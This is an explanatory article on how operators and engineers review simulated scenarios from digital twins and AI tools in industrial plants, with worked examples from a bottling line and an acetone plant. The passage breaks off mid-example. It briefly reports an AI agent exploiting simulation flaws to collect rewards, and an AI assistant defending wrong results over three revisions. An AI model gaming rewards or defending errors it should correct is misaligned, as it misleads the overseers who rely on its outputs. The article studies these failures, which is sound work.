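# Human verification of simulated scenarios in industrial AI: what operators can check, and where plausibility review fails

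## Simulated scenarios and the people who approve them

Human verification of simulated scenarios means that a person judges a computer-generated course of events before engineers use it to train or test an industrial AI system, or let a system act on it. Plants increasingly run software that works on situations that have not happened, such as a fault that may develop tonight or an untried production plan. A person's approval is often the last check before the plant responds.

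In a hypothetical but ordinary case, predictive software on a bottling line forecasts that the capping machine will jam in about six hours. The software then simulates the rest of the shift with the line running 10 percent slower, and the simulated machine does not jam. Both forecasts appear on the control-room screen beside a button marked "approve". The operator, who runs the line and decides whether a proposed action goes ahead, has a few minutes to choose and cannot watch the slower shift before choosing it.

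The operator sees a scenario, which is a described or simulated course of events with a starting state, a disturbance or action, and what follows. In a plausibility review, the operator judges whether the scenario could happen as shown, without running the real line. How good that judgement can be depends partly on the operator and partly on earlier steps that the operator never sees.

### From plant data to an approval request

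The chain begins with sensors on the line, which feed data to a digital twin, a computer model of one particular plant or machine that uses this data to stay up to date. *Validation of Digital Twins* (Hua, Lazarova-Molnar and Francis, 2022) contrasts this with a traditional simulation, which runs on historical data and keeps the same parameters throughout a run. The paper describes two data channels between the machine and its twin, one carrying measurements to the model and the other carrying results back. Either channel can run automatically or pass through a human operator. The approve button on the bottling line is part of the return channel.

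Inside the twin, a simulator steps the modelled line forward in time. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, call its output a simulation trace, a record of how the simulated system behaves over time. A synthetic scenario comes from a simulator or a generative model and has no recorded event behind it. Engineers create a reconfigured scenario by changing or recombining recorded events, equipment states or production settings, for example by replaying last winter's pump failure with this week's product in the pipes. The slower bottling shift is synthetic, although its starting state comes from real measurements.

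The operator sees a prediction that summarises one or more of these traces, and the number of traces matters. Law (2025), in *Secrets of Successful Simulation Studies*, simulated a licensing office with five clerks and one queue ten times, changing only the random numbers that set arrivals and service times. The average wait was 10.37 minutes in one run and 1.83 minutes in another. Either result would look reasonable to someone who worked there, but would be a bad basis on its own for deciding how many clerks to hire. An operator who sees a single simulated shift, with no indication of how much results vary between runs, has the same problem.

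Once an operator approves a scenario, it is usually carried out by an industrial controller, the dedicated computer that drives the machinery. *Digital twin lets operators supervise bottling equipment in laboratory test* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports an experiment at two Ecuadorian universities in which operators sent commands to real bottling equipment through its virtual copy, or digital twin. The equipment completed 99 of 100 command cycles, and the new machine state appeared in the twin an average of 302 milliseconds after the request. The controller kept authority over the machinery throughout. These figures measure how reliably and quickly the system handled commands, not whether an operator would notice a bad one.

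Companies already sell pieces of this chain. NVIDIA (2026) describes software in which AI agents investigate production problems such as a failed circuit board. IndustryWeek's sponsored article *How a Global Automotive Supplier Uses Digital Twins to Solve Production Problems* (2026) describes how the car-parts maker Brose tests operational changes in Siemens simulation software before making them on the factory floor. MIT Technology Review Insights' *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), custom content produced in partnership with the industrial software company AVEVA, promotes "living digital twins" for industrial plants. These are all vendor claims, so they are good evidence that such products are on the market but not of how well anyone reviews the output.

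### Three points of review

People may first review a scenario before the predictor is trained, long before an operator sees an approve button. Serious failures are rare and expensive to record, so engineers generate synthetic examples and train the predictor on those. The reviewer is usually the modeller who built the simulator, who looks over samples of the data and judges whether they resemble the plant. Simulators often leave out friction, sensor delays and noise, and Liu and David (2026) warn that the resulting mismatch with reality, the sim-to-real gap, passes into any AI that learns from the simulated data. A mistaken approval at this stage can therefore bias every later forecast, and the operator on shift has no sign of where the bias came from.

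A second review takes place when someone proposes a scenario for a test library, the stored set of situations engineers use to test each new version of a system. The reviewer is usually a process engineer, who knows what the equipment can physically do. Hua and colleagues describe a form of this testing that flags any input or output not listed as valid in a written specification. If the engineer has approved an impossible event, the team may spend weeks adapting a sound system to it. If the event is possible but its listed outcome is wrong, a faulty system can pass at every release until somebody corrects the entry. AI agents are starting to help with this stage. In the trade-press article *Before The Robot Arrives*, Saifoulline (2026) argues that a useful factory agent helps engineers discover what could go wrong before a machine arrives, and leaves the approval to others.

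In the bottling case, approval comes at the last point, immediately before a single action. Here the shift operator decides with the least time and the least access to the model's assumptions. A mistaken approval affects one decision, but it can stop the line, spoil product, damage equipment or injure a colleague. Hua and colleagues write that a badly validated model directly affects an operator's ability to make informed decisions about an anomaly.

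Plants will divide this work in different ways. In *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, Sargent (2015) says that the development team, the model's users or an independent third party can judge a model. Development teams frequently judge their own models, but Sargent considers the other two arrangements usually better. By that standard, the review before training has the weakest arrangement of the three review points, because a modeller often inspects data from their own simulator.

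The reviewer can make two kinds of error at every point. *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent and Balci, 2017) describes a framework from the early 1980s that treats validation as a statistical test. The probability of rejecting a valid model is the model builder's risk, α, and the probability of accepting an invalid one is the model user's risk, β. The same scheme applies to single scenarios, where α is the probability of a false rejection, meaning that a review rejects a sound scenario. A review's catch rate is the share of wrong scenarios it rejects, which equals 1 − β.

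An operator's catch rate and false rejection rate have to be read together. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scenarios are wrong. An operator who approves all 1,000 is right 98 percent of the time and never rejects a correct scenario, but catches none of the wrong ones. A plant that records only how often its operators agree with the software cannot tell this operator from an excellent reviewer.

Psychologists call it a commission error when a reviewer follows a machine's wrong recommendation, and an omission error when the reviewer misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Many experiments have documented automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Complacency means checking an automated function less than its reliability warrants.

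### Verification, validation and face validity

Engineers were asking how to tell whether a simulation is credible long before digital twins existed, and they came to distinguish verification from validation, two words that everyday speech treats as synonyms. Verification means checking whether the builders made the model or scenario as specified. For Law, the specification is a written assumptions document, and verification means checking that the computer program implements it correctly. Validation means checking whether the model matches the real system well enough for its use. The distinction took time to settle. Sargent and Balci point out that a well-known 1967 article by Naylor and Finger has "Verification" in its title but describes validation methods. In the modern vocabulary, the bottling operator is mostly validating, however the button is labelled, because the operator can't see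 the program code and the useful question is whether the real line would behave this way.

A model can also be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another, and Sargent adds that success under many tested conditions does not guarantee validity under all others. A model's validated range is the set of conditions under which someone has compared its predictions with real measurements. Suppose engineers have compared the bottling twin with the real line at full speed and at 95 percent. The proposal to run at 90 percent then falls outside the validated range, but the simulated shift will look the same on the screen as one inside it.

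The test closest to what the operator does is called face validity. *Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2005) defines it as asking people who know the system whether the model or its behaviour is reasonable. The paper lists more than a dozen techniques, many of which test the model in ways that a reader's impression does not. In an extreme-condition test, the modeller enters an unlikely combination of values and checks that the output still makes sense; with no work in process, for instance, production should usually be zero. In historical data validation, the modeller builds the model from part of the records and tests it on the rest. In predictive validation, the modeller uses the model to forecast the system's behaviour, then compares the forecast with what the system did.

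Knowledgeable people do find errors when asked to review a model, sometimes large ones. Law describes a model of a pet-food factory in which the analysts had treated the chunky-meat line as unimportant and modelled it simply. At a structured walk-through, a meeting to go through the assumptions one by one, machine operators said that this part of the plant was far more complex. The analysts added machine breakdowns and competition for shared resources, and a mixer operator prompted further changes after the first runs. The case comes from a consultant's own practice and includes no count of the errors the operators missed, but it is fair evidence that people on the floor know things about a plant that modellers do not. However, these operators had a meeting, a written list of assumptions and permission to argue, and an operator with an approve button may have none of these.

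The literature still treats face validity as one test among several, partly because experts can judge outputs only roughly. Sargent (2015) observes that experts often know in which direction an output should move and frequently know its rough size. That is enough to reject a simulation in which slowing the line raises its top speed, but usually not to tell a 4 percent loss of output from a 9 percent loss, and that difference may determine which of two settings is better. Comparing the simulation with measurements can detect errors of this size. Law's team checked a model of a paper-products plant against the plant's two existing machines and found throughput within 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the real figures. Machine utilisation was off by 1.7 and 11 percent, and the analysts traced the larger error to an operator who was not following company policy. Head office then used the model to decide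 against a third machine, saving $1.4 million.

A model's appearance can also mislead reviewers. Law distinguishes validity from credibility and calls a model credible when managers and other key people accept it as correct. A model can have either quality without the other. Law's example is a model that people accept because of an impressive three-dimensional animation, although it may not be technically sound. Digital twins often come with such graphics, so better graphics may raise a reviewer's confidence without making the predictions more accurate.

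Published procedures reflect these worries. Sargent (2015) recommends at least a face-validity check every time developers revise the conceptual model, and then, where possible, a comparison with data from the real system under several sets of conditions before anyone relies on the result. Hua and colleagues say validation typically starts with a largely subjective face-validity step, followed by a quantitative one. Newer work on digital twins keeps the same order. *Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation (TEVV) of Digital Twins* (2025) uses face validity to gauge "initial plausibility" and lists comparison with physical measurements separately. *The Composition of Digital Twins for Systems-of-Systems* (2025), a literature review, lists manual evaluation by domain experts among its methods but finds that simulation-based testing and co-simulation, in which several simulators run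 together, are the most widely adopted.

This advice does not fit the operator's task well. The quantitative step needs data from the real system, and Sargent (2015) concludes that high confidence in a model is usually unattainable when nobody can collect such data. A scenario awaiting approval has not happened yet, so it has produced no real data. Engineers can and should compare the twin with the line at nearby settings, but unless they have done so thoroughly, the operator's impression has to serve as the whole validation, although nobody in the literature proposed using it that way.

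A digital twin's validation goes out of date as machines wear, sensors drift and products change, so Hua and colleagues want validation to continue throughout the twin's life. They also describe expert visual inspection as tedious and error-prone. *Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (Lucio, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 70 simulation-based applications in which only one study included any periodic evaluation after the twin went into use. It also cites *Verification and validation of digital twins* (Bitencourt, Wooley and Harris, 2025), a review of manufacturing applications which found that very few publications include automated continuous validation and that most rely on manual inspection or static indicators. Much of the work of noticing that a twin has drifted therefore falls to people by default.

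### What researchers have measured so far

There is very little research on how well the people who approve simulated scenarios perform. *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (Liu and David, 2025) surveys research on digital twins that supply simulated data or virtual training environments for AI. It covers 22 studies, selected from 1,775 candidate papers in a search that ended in mid-2024. Sixteen use fully autonomous twins, two use twins under human supervision, one more has a person carry out the actions, and three have no full twin. Liu and David report "an overall ignorance of human factors", referring both to the experts who might guide the AI and to the people who develop and operate the twins.

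The survey also found that nine of the 22 studies never update the simulator after building it, so its match with the physical system can only get worse as that system changes. Descriptions of the simulation methods earned 45.5 percent of the available quality points, against 90.9 percent for descriptions of the AI, and none of the studies came with a data supplement or replication package. In one study, Matulis and colleagues had human observers watch an AI agent in its virtual environment and step in when it exploited flaws in the simulation to collect rewards. Liu and David discuss this as a way of training better agents but do not discuss how often the observers caught the agent doing so.

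The survey gives no reason to think that human reviewers do well or badly, since the question has been neglected. Half of its studies concern communication networks and only two concern manufacturing. All of them are about preparing AI systems, so the survey is most informative about review before training and least informative about an operator approving one change on one shift. The available evidence on that decision comes mostly from related tasks, such as doctors working with wrong automated diagnoses, people trying to spot synthetic images, and engineers reviewing simulations for design. These tasks only partly resemble the operator's, because a doctor who doubts an automated diagnosis can go back to the patient's scan, whereas the bottling operator has no slower shift to examine.

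## How errors get into a scenario before review

The bottling operator can detect an error in the simulated shift only if it shows on the screen, and many errors don't. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), about software that simulates atoms and molecules, distinguishes loud errors, which stop a run, from silent ones, which let it finish with data that look plausible but have lost their physical meaning. One example is the time step, the interval by which the simulator advances its clock. A step of 10 femtoseconds crashes the run immediately, while a step of 3 femtoseconds corrupts the results without warning. The larger step is safer because a crashed run produces no results that a reviewer could approve.

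Any scenario that reaches an operator has therefore already passed one test, which is that it ran. Silent errors can still enter at each step of building it. On the bottling line they might look like this:

| Where the error enters | Bottling-line example | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A manager asks for a slower capping machine, and the software slows the whole line | A mismatch, if the screen shows the software's reading beside the original words |
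| Starting state | The twin still assumes last week's caps | An old value, if the screen lists starting values |
| Parameter | Clearing a jam takes 20 minutes, but the model has 2 | Usually nothing, unless the result is absurd |
| Physics | The model leaves out the way caps soften on hot days | Nothing on the screen, though the operator may know about it |
| Accompanying events | The simulated shift has no cleaning stop | A gap in the timeline, if the screen shows one |
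| Validated range | Engineers tested the model at 95 and 100 percent speed, and the scenario runs at 90 | Nothing, unless the screen states the range |
| Frequencies in a set | Nearly all of 500 simulated jams have the same cause | Nothing in any single scenario |

### Misread requests

Language models increasingly turn plain-language requests into settings that a simulator can run. Ko and Lin (2026), in *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, built such a system and recorded where it went wrong. They tested it on a virtual hospital department that sorts surgical instruments on four lines, each with a robot arm that picks instruments of specified types and places them at assigned positions. One operator oversees all four lines and types requests, such as a higher output target or a new order of priority.

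Ko and Lin call the system's three steps propose, verify and decide. In the propose step, a language model turns the request into a structured record of lines, instruments and targets, and the software generates three candidate strategies that keep those terms but vary other settings. In the verify step, the software converts each candidate into a scenario, runs it in the digital twin and checks the result against mandatory constraints such as throughput. In the decide step, it ranks the candidates that passed and shows the best one with its evidence to the operator, who can accept it, revise the request or cancel. If no candidate passes, the software shows the reasons and prompts the operator to revise the request.

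The researchers scored 30 test records at seven checkpoints. A simple question about a line's status needs no simulation, so the number of records scored varies by checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | What has to be right | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| CP0 | The input makes sense and the system supports it | 22 of 30 |
| CP1 | The system identifies the intent and any missing fields | 26 of 30 |
| CP2 | The structured output has the required fields and types | 12 of 12 |
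| CP3 | The output keeps the meaning of the request | 14 of 27 |
| CP4 | The simulation runs and produces the required evidence | 7 of 9 |
| CP5 | The results satisfy the constraints | 4 of 7 |
| CP6 | A person confirms the final result | 4 of 4 |

The researchers assigned some of these scores afterwards from saved records, so a failure in the table does not always mean the system stopped the request there. Every structured output had the right format (CP2), but the meaning was wrong in 13 of 27 cases (CP3).

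Two of the 30 records compared language models, and the other 28 tested the workflow. Eighteen of those 28 met expectations, including some in which the right outcome was a refusal. For example, when the operator asked for at least 120 instruments an hour on every line, all three candidates fell short and the system correctly recommended none. The system completed three of ten strategy requests without manual correction. It caught seven of eight deliberately invalid inputs, including a negative throughput target and an instruction that contradicted itself about which lines to change. The eighth set a target for line "-2", which does not exist, and the request went ahead until the test script cancelled it.

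In one case the operator asked line 1 to handle everything except scissors first. The language model translated this into first-come, first-served, and the simulator ran that rule and reported zero deviation from it. The report was accurate, but the rule was not what the operator had asked for. The system later rejected the plan, but only because throughput was too low. On a faster line, the same plan could have reached the operator as a verified recommendation. The run took 129 seconds, close to the 128-second average for runs that led to recommendations, so its duration did not reveal the error either.

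Operators can see this error only if the interface shows the translated request. If "first-come, first-served" appeared next to the original request, an operator would probably notice the problem at once. Someone watching only the simulated robots would see instruments going to their proper places.

The model comparison produced the same kind of error. Three language models each processed the same request three times. All nine outputs had a valid structure, but only two kept the request's meaning. In every attempt, one model applied a throughput target for line 1 to all four lines. A single request is not enough to estimate how often such errors happen, but the results show that valid structure is weak evidence that an output is correct.

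On average, the system took 12.94 seconds to give a first response the operator could act on, and 164.39 seconds to run a simulation and collect the evidence. The whole test process, from request to final record, averaged 607.69 seconds, or about ten minutes. The three averages cover different sets of cases, and none includes the time a person needs to read the result and decide. Ko and Lin consider the workflow suitable for changes that people can simulate in advance, which would exclude many decisions an operator has to make within minutes.

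The perfect score at CP6 does not show how well operators catch errors. Ko and Lin played the operators themselves and later judged the outcomes. The four records came from only three distinct simulation runs, and Ko and Lin found all of them sound, so the final review had no wrong scenario to catch. They did not measure human effort or the system's effect on wrong decisions overall, and they did not compare the twin with a physical line. They warn that checks sharing a biased simulation can all accept the same false evidence.

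Misreadings also turn up when AI agents build the simulation itself. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, gave agents short written descriptions of production lines and compared the resulting models with reference models. Of 243 attempts, 207 were valid, six hit a usage limit, and 30 produced a model that ran but gave a wrong answer. In nine of those 30, the description said that demand "has doubled", and the agents doubled it even though the starting model already included the increase. The wording was ambiguous, and a hurried engineer might have made the same mistake. The agents asked no questions, but they reported their assumptions, so a reviewer who read those reports had some chance of finding the error.

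*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher error rates on a harder task, writing input files for physics simulations. The researchers gave language models 220 requests and compared the resulting files with versions written by experts. For three models, between 41 and 60 percent of the files that ran described a different problem from the one requested. Among newer models, the share ranged from 30 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 68 percent for GPT-6 Sol. The researchers ran the GPT models with reasoning switched off and took one output per request, so agents that test and revise their work may do better. Of the 63 wrong files that the researchers could compare, 56 gave a solution more than 1 percent away from the expert's.

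Song and colleagues also tried to repair the files automatically by having software compare each file with the language model's own summary of the request. When the summary was wrong, the repair often damaged correct code. GPT-5.4 mini made its file worse in 35 cases, and in 28 of them it changed the file to fit its own misreading of the request. A message that a scenario "matches the request" may mean only that the scenario matches the model's summary.

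### Stale starting states and wrong parameters

After receiving a request, the software loads the current state of the plant. That state can be wrong because a sensor has drifted or nobody has recorded a change. It can also be wrong when every sensor works. *FacProcessTwin* (2026) describes software that builds a digital twin of a food-manufacturing line and links each process step to a live data tag, the label under which the plant's computers store a measurement. If the software links a cooking step to the neighbouring cooker's thermometer, the scenario starts from a genuine, current reading of the wrong machine. The designers treat a wrong link as a safety hazard and refer ambiguous links to an operator.

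Some errors in the starting state have little effect on the outcome. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, simulated 20 building zones for 30 days, with a controller that increased ventilation when carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million. The controller relied on drifting sensors, and Saad Saoud compared its decisions with those of an ideal controller that used the true values. The decisions differed in 2.59 percent of cases at normal drift and 7.00 percent at eight times that level, but air quality, energy use and comfort barely changed. The building is entirely synthetic, and errors that have little effect on a gentle ventilation system might matter more in a press or a chemical reactor. Saad Saoud also points out that a small measurement error near a control threshold can have disproportionate consequences.

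Shift operators can catch a stale starting state more easily than most other errors because they know what is on the line today. They still need to see the starting values, which are missing from a summary that reads only "no jam predicted".

Parameters are harder to check, because an operator often has no reason to know the right number. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) follows a researcher with no background in fluid mechanics who used AI assistants to model a reactor that grows graphene on copper foil. An assistant set the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45. The error remained through 13 further prompts because no later step required anyone to look at the number again. Chiang and He call this silent drift. An early mistake like this can end up in every scenario engineers later run on the model.

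A very large parameter error may be easy to see, depending on which output the reviewer looks at. In two of Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira's silent failures, an agent read minutes as hours and reported a throughput 60 times too low. Anyone who knew the line would reject that figure. However, the task was to find the best way to divide buffer space between machines, and both agents did. A reviewer who saw only the recommendation would have missed the error, though in these cases it would have done no harm.

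People make these errors as well. For comparison, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira each built two of the models by hand. One of them made the same mistake in both models, typing an average time into a field meant for a rate. They corrected both entries before counting the models as valid.

### Missing physics and missing events

A scenario can have the right request, state and parameters and still leave out something important. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira simulated automated vehicles carrying parts between three machines, using several models of how the vehicles travel. The simplest model gave every trip a constant duration. With two vehicles in narrow single-lane aisles, it predicted that a part would spend an average of 787 seconds in the system. A model in which the vehicles could block one another gave 983 seconds. The 983-second average comes from only five runs, which ranged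 from 638 to 1,248 seconds, and the vehicles were simulated, not real. Still, the constant-time model cannot produce a traffic jam, and 787 seconds does not look suspicious on its own.

In Chiang and He's reactor model, the AI assistant left out a factor that slows graphene growth as carbon covers the copper and less bare surface remains. If θ is the covered fraction, the rate at which carbon arrives on the surface should include the factor (1 − θ)<sup>α</sup>, where α sets how strongly growth slows, so that deposition falls to zero when the surface is full. Together with other mistakes in the same part of the model, including an upside-down formula for gas density, the omission made the copper fill up about 200 times too fast.

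The solver still converged on an answer that looked reasonable to a newcomer. Chiang and He call such a result a false summit. Over three revisions, the assistant defended its wrong results with arguments about the relative speeds of reaction and gas transport. An expert in graphene growth might have objected, but a reviewer without that knowledge would have seen a plausible scenario with a technical explanation.

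Song and colleagues showed that such errors may be hard to see in a simulation's output. They made five separate changes to a problem in which a substance diffuses around a circular hole. They let the hole absorb the substance, removed a source, made the material uniform, solved for the steady state instead of the change over time, and started from the wrong distribution. All five runs converged and produced smooth, plausible pictures.

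Better sensors do not always solve the problem. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), on 3D printing and similar processes, notes that the model and the plant inevitably diverge when a factor is not a variable in the model and engineers cannot infer it from the sensors. The twin then has no data that could trigger a warning. The best evidence may be an operator's memory of what happens on a humid day, as it was when machine operators corrected Law's pet-food model.

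Accompanying events are the other things that happen when a disturbance occurs, such as a person leaving a station or an alarm stopping a second machine. In Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira's experiment, half of the 30 silent failures came from leaving out the same accompanying event. The agents stopped two stations for the operator's break but did not send the operator on break, so the model counted the break as work and put the operator's utilisation at 94 percent instead of 88. Throughput and queue lengths were correct, so a reviewer who checked only those would have approved the model, and a manager deciding whether to hire a second operator would have used the wrong utilisation figure.

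Reconfigured scenarios seem especially likely to lack the conditions that accompanied the original events. When engineers copy a recorded pump failure into a different shift, they can easily leave out the low tank level or reduced staffing that came with it. The scenario looks well founded because each remaining event really happened, but the combination may never occur.

An accompanying event can also be present but involve the wrong equipment. In a published, expert-built model of a welding workshop for offshore-wind foundations, one assembly task occupied a crane in the wrong part of the building. Correcting the error raised the estimate from 4.84 to 4.98 working days per foundation, a difference of about 3 percent, which is too small for most people to notice by eye. The error was discovered only when AI agents modeled the workshop from a written description and their models differed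 from the published one.

### Models outside their validated range

Each equation in a model, like the model as a whole, is valid only within a limited range. In the graphene reactor, gas enters at room temperature and heats by about 970 degrees, which reduces its density roughly fourfold. Both AI assistants nevertheless described the movement of methane with an equation for gas of constant density. They used ∇·(**u**Y), where **u** is the gas velocity and Y is methane's share of the mass, but they needed ∇·(ρ**u**Y), which includes the density ρ.

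The wrong form removed methane from the simulated gas, about 73 percent of it in one limiting case. Some methane should disappear in this reactor because the growing graphene consumes it, and Chiang and He report that the false loss had the same shape as a real one. The equation is standard and works well for gas at a steady temperature, but nothing in the output showed that the reactor was outside the conditions the equation suits.

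An operator is unlikely to notice this kind of error without knowing which conditions the engineers tested, and that information is usually in a validation report rather than on the control-room screen.

### Sound scenarios in a misleading set

The last kind of error appears only across a set of scenarios. Engineers often generate thousands of scenarios to train a predictor or fill a test library, and the proportions matter as much as the contents. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) tested synthetic records of road crashes and found that one generator produced too many of the most common categories of weather, lighting, location and injury. A reviewer could find each record believable, but a predictor trained on them would still have too few unusual crashes to learn from. The data cover roads, not factories, but a plant that generates too many ordinary jams and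 too few rare ones has the same problem.

Comparing summary statistics, such as averages and frequencies, for the synthetic and real data can detect wrong proportions but can miss individual records that make no sense. *Generative Augmentation of Imbalanced Flight Records for Flight Diversion Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a very short flight time on a long route. Short flight times and long routes are both common, so separate checks of time and distance would find nothing wrong, even though the combination is implausible.

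Spoor, Matthes and colleagues (2024), in *Validation Towards Realistic Synthetic Datasets in Production Planning*, studied the problem using 170,787 real records of products' routes through the workstations at one manufacturer. The records covered 73 workstations and had up to 77 steps each. The researchers generated synthetic routes in four ways, then trained a neural network on real routes to score how unusual each synthetic one was. They flagged any synthetic route that scored more unusual than every real route in the comparison.

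One generator chose each next workstation based only on the current one, so it could combine ordinary steps into an unusual route. The check flagged 5.13 percent of its records for an unusual combination of workstations and 1.54 percent for an unusual order. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, also takes earlier steps into account, and the corresponding rates for its records were only 0.004 and 0.005 percent. A flagged route may be rare rather than impossible, so these figures are not exact rates of impossible routes. The data come from production planning, though Spoor and colleagues also suggest using the method for intralogistics, the movement of materials within a plant.

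An average can hide these records because a route that is far too long and another that is far too short cancel out. Something similar happened on a small scale in Ko and Lin's experiment. Across eight simulation runs, the robots placed an average of 97.5 percent of the checked instruments within 6 centimetres of their targets, but no single run had that score. One run scored only 80 percent, so the other seven must all have scored 100.

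Reading a few individual records does not compensate for this. If 1.54 percent of routes are bad, a reviewer who reads 20 at random has about a 27 percent chance of seeing a bad one. Yet practitioners in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) most often validated synthetic data by "spot-checking" or "eyeballing" it. They also described validation as a bottleneck and said their companies gave it a lower priority than generating more data.

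### What engineers say about trusting generated scenarios

Engineers who test complex machines have similar worries. *Generative AI in Simulation-Based Test Environments for Large-Scale Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sadrnezhaad, Hernández López and colleagues, 2025) reports on a one-day workshop with 33 participants from universities and six companies headquartered in Sweden. Three of the companies were in the automotive sector, and the others worked in aerospace, communications and cybersecurity. Participants saw potential in generative AI, especially for creating near-accidents and other rare situations that engineers struggle to write by hand.

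One discussion group asked whether engineers could trust AI-generated data and models, and how anyone would prove that they could. Another said it was hard to detect where a simulation differs from reality, and raised the risk of hallucinations, which are details that a language model invents. An automotive company said it struggled to keep its models accurate as simulations grew more complex. The aerospace company compares simulated output with data from real flights, but many of its simulator components work best on their own, and it finds the interactions between subsystems hard to model. Missing physics and missing events are likely to go unnoticed in those interactions.

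Sadrnezhaad and colleagues also found no well-defined metrics for automatically judging the quality of generated scenarios, although companies need them to decide which scenarios to run with limited computing time. Published methods often rely on people to validate scenarios by hand, which does not scale to industry's large datasets. The communications company also warned about over-reliance on AI-generated code.

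These are opinions from one day of discussion, and two of the six companies reported no direct experience using generative AI in simulators. Nobody at the workshop counted how many generated scenarios were wrong or how many of those reviewers caught. Sadrnezhaad and colleagues conclude that current generative tools suit one-off or exploratory work better than production use, where companies need more automation and more reason to trust the output.

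## Which checks an operator can make

An operator who can't see inside the model can do more than judge whether a scenario looks right. Some checks need only arithmetic and a few readings, others need another run of the simulator, and one requires waiting to see what the plant does next. Sargent says in an early tutorial that no procedure exists for choosing among validation techniques. The table below combines some of those techniques with ordinary process arithmetic. No published trial appears to have measured how many wrong scenarios operators catch this way, so the argument for each check is based on how it works.

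| Check | Data it needs | Error it exposes | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state against live readings | Starting values with their times, current readings | An old value or a link to the wrong sensor | A faulty sensor that feeds both the twin and the screen |
| Conservation of mass and energy | Flows, compositions, tank levels, heat supplied | Material or heat that appears or vanishes | Equipment that performs worse than the model assumes |
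| Limits and rates of change | Equipment ratings, tank sizes, past response times | Impossible values and changes that happen too fast | A machine that no longer reaches its rating |
| Order of cause and effect | Event times, a known chain of causes | An effect that comes before its cause | A different fault with the same early signs |
| Replay of a past event | Recorded inputs and outcomes | Missing physics that mattered in that event | Whatever did not matter then, or has changed since |
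| Change of one input | A second simulation run | No response, or one in the wrong direction | A response of the wrong size |
| Position in the validated range | The conditions that engineers tested | Use of the model outside those conditions | Drift since the tests |
| Early predictions against new measurements | Predictions with times, the next readings | A divergence that starts early | A divergence that starts late |

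### Starting values

The operator can compare the simulator's starting values with live readings and check the timestamp on each. Timing matters because the plant keeps changing while the simulator runs. Hua and colleagues warn that by the time a digital twin delivers its results, the plant may have changed so much that the latest validation no longer applies.

Agreement between the twin and the screen means little if both depend on the same faulty sensor. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone, built to test AI agents on equipment faults. One fault makes the reactor's pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. The normal pressure is 3.0 bar, and at 4.0 bar the protective system stops the heating and opens the vents. With this fault, the display would show 2.8 bar when the true pressure was 4.0, which would look almost normal. A twin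 fed by that sensor would also start at 2.8, so the two would agree. A second, independent pressure sensor would reveal the fault, provided the operator can see both readings.

### Balances in an acetone plant

The acetone plant also suits a material balance, because Vyas and Mercangöz publish its normal flows. Each hour, 100 kilomoles (kmol) of isopropanol enter the reactor, which converts 70 percent of it. Each molecule that reacts becomes one molecule of acetone and one of hydrogen. A kilomole is a fixed number of molecules, which makes the reaction easy to follow.

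The hydrogen leaves through a vent, and the liquid flows to a distillation column. Acetone boils at a lower temperature than isopropanol, so it rises through the column as vapour. A condenser turns the vapour back into liquid, which collects in a drum. Pumps return some of this liquid to the column as reflux and send the rest out as the product, or distillate. Most of the unreacted isopropanol leaves at the bottom of the column.

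The distillate flow is 73.2 kmol/h and the bottoms flow is 26.8. Acetone makes up a fraction of 0.942 of the distillate and 0.040 of the bottoms. An operator can check these figures with a calculator:

- Total liquid leaving: 73.2 + 26.8 = 100.0 kmol/h, the same as the feed.
- Acetone leaving: (73.2 × 0.942) + (26.8 × 0.040) ≈ 70.0 kmol/h, which matches 70 percent conversion of the feed.

The liquid total balances in kilomoles only because each molecule of liquid isopropanol that reacts produces one molecule of liquid acetone. The same check in tonnes must include the hydrogen. About 6.01 tonnes of isopropanol enter each hour, and 4.07 tonnes of acetone, 1.80 of isopropanol and 0.14 of hydrogen leave. An operator who counted only the two liquids would find 0.14 tonnes missing and might reject a sound scenario.

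Operators can check energy in a similar way. The reaction absorbs 68 kilojoules per mole, so making 70 kmol of acetone an hour takes about 1.3 megawatts, not counting the heat needed to warm the feed or cover losses. A scenario in which conversion stays at 70 percent for hours after the heating stops cannot be right.

A balance doesn't have to close at every moment, because tanks can fill or empty. If a scenario raises the distillate to 80 kmol/h and leaves the feed and bottoms unchanged, 6.8 kmol more leaves each hour than enters. That can happen for a while if the liquid stored in the plant falls at the same rate. If every level in the scenario stays constant, the flows and levels are inconsistent.

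Real flow meters also have errors. With a meter accurate to 2 percent, the distillate reading would be uncertain by about 1.5 kmol/h, so a mismatch of that size could come from the meter alone. Vyas and Mercangöz report that their acetone balance closes to within 0.01 kmol/h, but they calculate it from exact simulated values.

Their plant also shows that flows can balance even when the reaction rate is unrealistic. Industry normally makes acetone from isopropanol as a gas, at much higher temperatures. Vyas and Mercangöz changed the reaction rate so that the simulated reaction could run in liquid at about 336 kelvin (63 °C). They are open about this, since they wanted a test bed for faults rather than a factory design. The flows still balance because a balance counts only what enters and leaves.

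### A false scenario that balances

An operator could carefully check a wrong scenario for the same plant and still approve it. Suppose the plant is running at 80 percent of its normal feed, and the software proposes a return to full feed. In the simulated shift, the column pressure holds steady at 1.0 bar.

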